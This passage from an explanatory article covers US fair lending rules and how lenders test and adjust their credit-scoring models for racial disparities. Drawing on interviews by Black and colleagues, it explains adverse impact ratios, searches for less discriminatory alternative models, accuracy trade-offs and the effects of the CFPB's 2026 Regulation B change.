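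Under the credit act, non-profits can still run programmes for their members or for economically disadvantaged people, but they can't use race as a criterion if a commercial lender participates. Governments can authorise programmes by law, and courts and agencies can order them, so settlements can still include them. The bureau also confirmed that lenders don't need the exception for programmes based on place or income that are open to every race, provided the criteria aren't proxies or pretexts.

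A bank could therefore still offer our buyer a grant because the house is in a low-income area. The bank would be wise to choose the area for its incomes or home ownership rate and to record its reasons, because choosing the same area for its racial make-up might be illegal.

### How lenders test and change their models

Lenders rarely publish how they check their models for discrimination. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations about these checks. The interviews covered consumer lending in general, not just mortgages, and included nobody from smaller lenders. Every interviewee who worked for a lender described a team responsible for fair lending, but the teams' methods differed widely.

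A typical review starts with the inputs. Staff check that no input is a protected trait or an obvious proxy for one, and that each has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. They may also measure how closely each input correlates with race. Some lenders keep colour-coded lists of variables. They ban red ones from models, look more closely at yellow ones and accept green ones as having a clear link to credit.

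Lenders then test for gaps between groups in the models that matter most to consumers, such as those for approvals and prices. One common measure is the adverse impact ratio. If a model approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, the ratio is 60/80, or 0.75. Another measure divides the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. The lenders had no official threshold for either measure, so each decided how large a gap had to be before it investigated.

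When the gap is too large, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative, usually by removing one input at a time. For a model with 40 inputs, an analyst trains 40 new models, each missing a different input, and compares their accuracy and gaps with the original's. If leaving out the length of an applicant's credit history narrows the gap from 12 points to 10 without reducing accuracy, the lender has found an alternative.

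This method, like deleting proxies one by one, works poorly when several inputs carry the same information. Testing every pair of 40 inputs would require 780 models, and the problem could involve three or more inputs. One engineer called the method "old school" and said it no longer works.

A few lenders search much more widely. They build thousands of models with different inputs and settings, then pick the one with the smallest racial gap among those that perform within 1 or 2% of the best. Race affects only the choice among finished models, which made one lender's lawyers comfortable with the method. Another engineer's company trained models against each other to reduce bias and found this much more effective than dropping inputs.

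Many lenders also keep the people who build models away from data on race, so that nobody can accuse them of using it. A separate team runs the tests, and at some lenders the modellers can't see the results. One engineer described having to change a model without being told what was wrong with it. Another lender gave modellers a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could run it. The lender's lawyer explained that a modeller who ran it 150 times could have used the results to infer the demographic data.

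Keeping modellers away from bias testing makes sense if the main danger is that they will slip race into a model. But if the danger is that ordinary inputs carry the effects of discrimination, this separation prevents the people who understand the inputs best from seeing which ones widen the gap. Some lenders have started letting one team build the most accurate model it can and then test it for bias.

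### How much accuracy lenders will give up

A lender that finds a fairer model may not use it. Executives make the decision with advice from the fair lending team, and they can accept the legal risk and keep the original model. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that several companies tolerated no loss of performance.

One vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in a model's accuracy was meaningful. On their ranking measure, a change that small would alter the order of one in a million pairs of borrowers. In a test on 10,000 loans, chance alone would normally move the figure by thousands of times as much. Another vendor pointed out that the same companies may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or even 5% before they retrain it. If they can accept that loss between updates, it is hard to see why a much smaller one should rule out a fairer model.

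The interviewees were describing ordinary alternatives, some nearly as accurate as the original. A stricter limit would be easier to defend for a change that hid risk, such as treating a 90% loan as an 85% one. Many lenders refuse even a trivial loss of accuracy to narrow a gap, so they are a long way from adjusting accurate inputs for past discrimination.

### Past defaults as the standard of fairness

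One lender checked whether a new model's predictions would widen the gap between the past default rates of Black and white borrowers. If they didn't, the lender considered the model a low fair lending risk. It regarded a predicted default rate in line with a group's past rate as a satisfactory business justification for the gap.

Suppose 8.3% of Black borrowers and 2.3% of white borrowers had defaulted on the lender's past loans, as in Elzayn and colleagues' data. A model that predicted those rates would pass, but it would fail if it predicted 10% for Black borrowers and 2.3% for white borrowers.

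The test can reveal inputs that make Black applicants look riskier than they are. But if redlining contributed to some past defaults, those defaults become part of the standard the lender uses to judge whether the next model is fair.

The age of the loans used to build a model also matters. Suppose 15% of Black borrowers defaulted on loans from 2006, when many had expensive subprime mortgages, and about 8% would default on today's loans. A model that predicted 12% would look like an improvement on the 2006 rate but would overestimate their current risk by half. The lender should at least use recent loans with terms similar to those it offers now.

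A model with normalised inputs would easily pass this test, which checks only for a wider gap, because it would predict fewer defaults among Black borrowers than history suggests. A lender that relied on the test alone could therefore miss an adjustment that left it with too little set aside for losses.

### Evidence since the rule changed

Black and colleagues finished their interviews before the 2026 rule, so the interviews can't show how lenders responded to it. Interviewees said lenders had done the testing mostly because of regulators' examinations, not the threat of lawsuits. A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". Another warned that testing without a legal duty could itself create legal risk.

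Before it changed Regulation B, the CFPB announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue redlining or bias cases "based solely on statistical evidence". Black and colleagues say this essentially ended its reviews for disparate impact. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes the new rule as one of several moves by the Trump administration to curb fair lending supervision and enforcement.

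The most direct evidence of a change since then is an allegation in a lawsuit to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and its fellow plaintiffs allege that lenders have reduced or ended their demand for the two companies' fair lending services. The companies are in a good position to know, but they also need to show the court that the rule has harmed them. The plaintiffs made the allegation in May, two months before the rule took effect, so it can't show what lenders did afterwards.

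One commenter on the proposal expected banks to keep their compliance programmes largely unchanged, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate-impact claims. This prediction is more plausible for mortgages than for car loans or credit cards, which the Fair Housing Act generally doesn't cover. A mortgage lender that stops testing would save some money now, but it could have trouble defending its model if an applicant sued or a later administration resumed the examinations.
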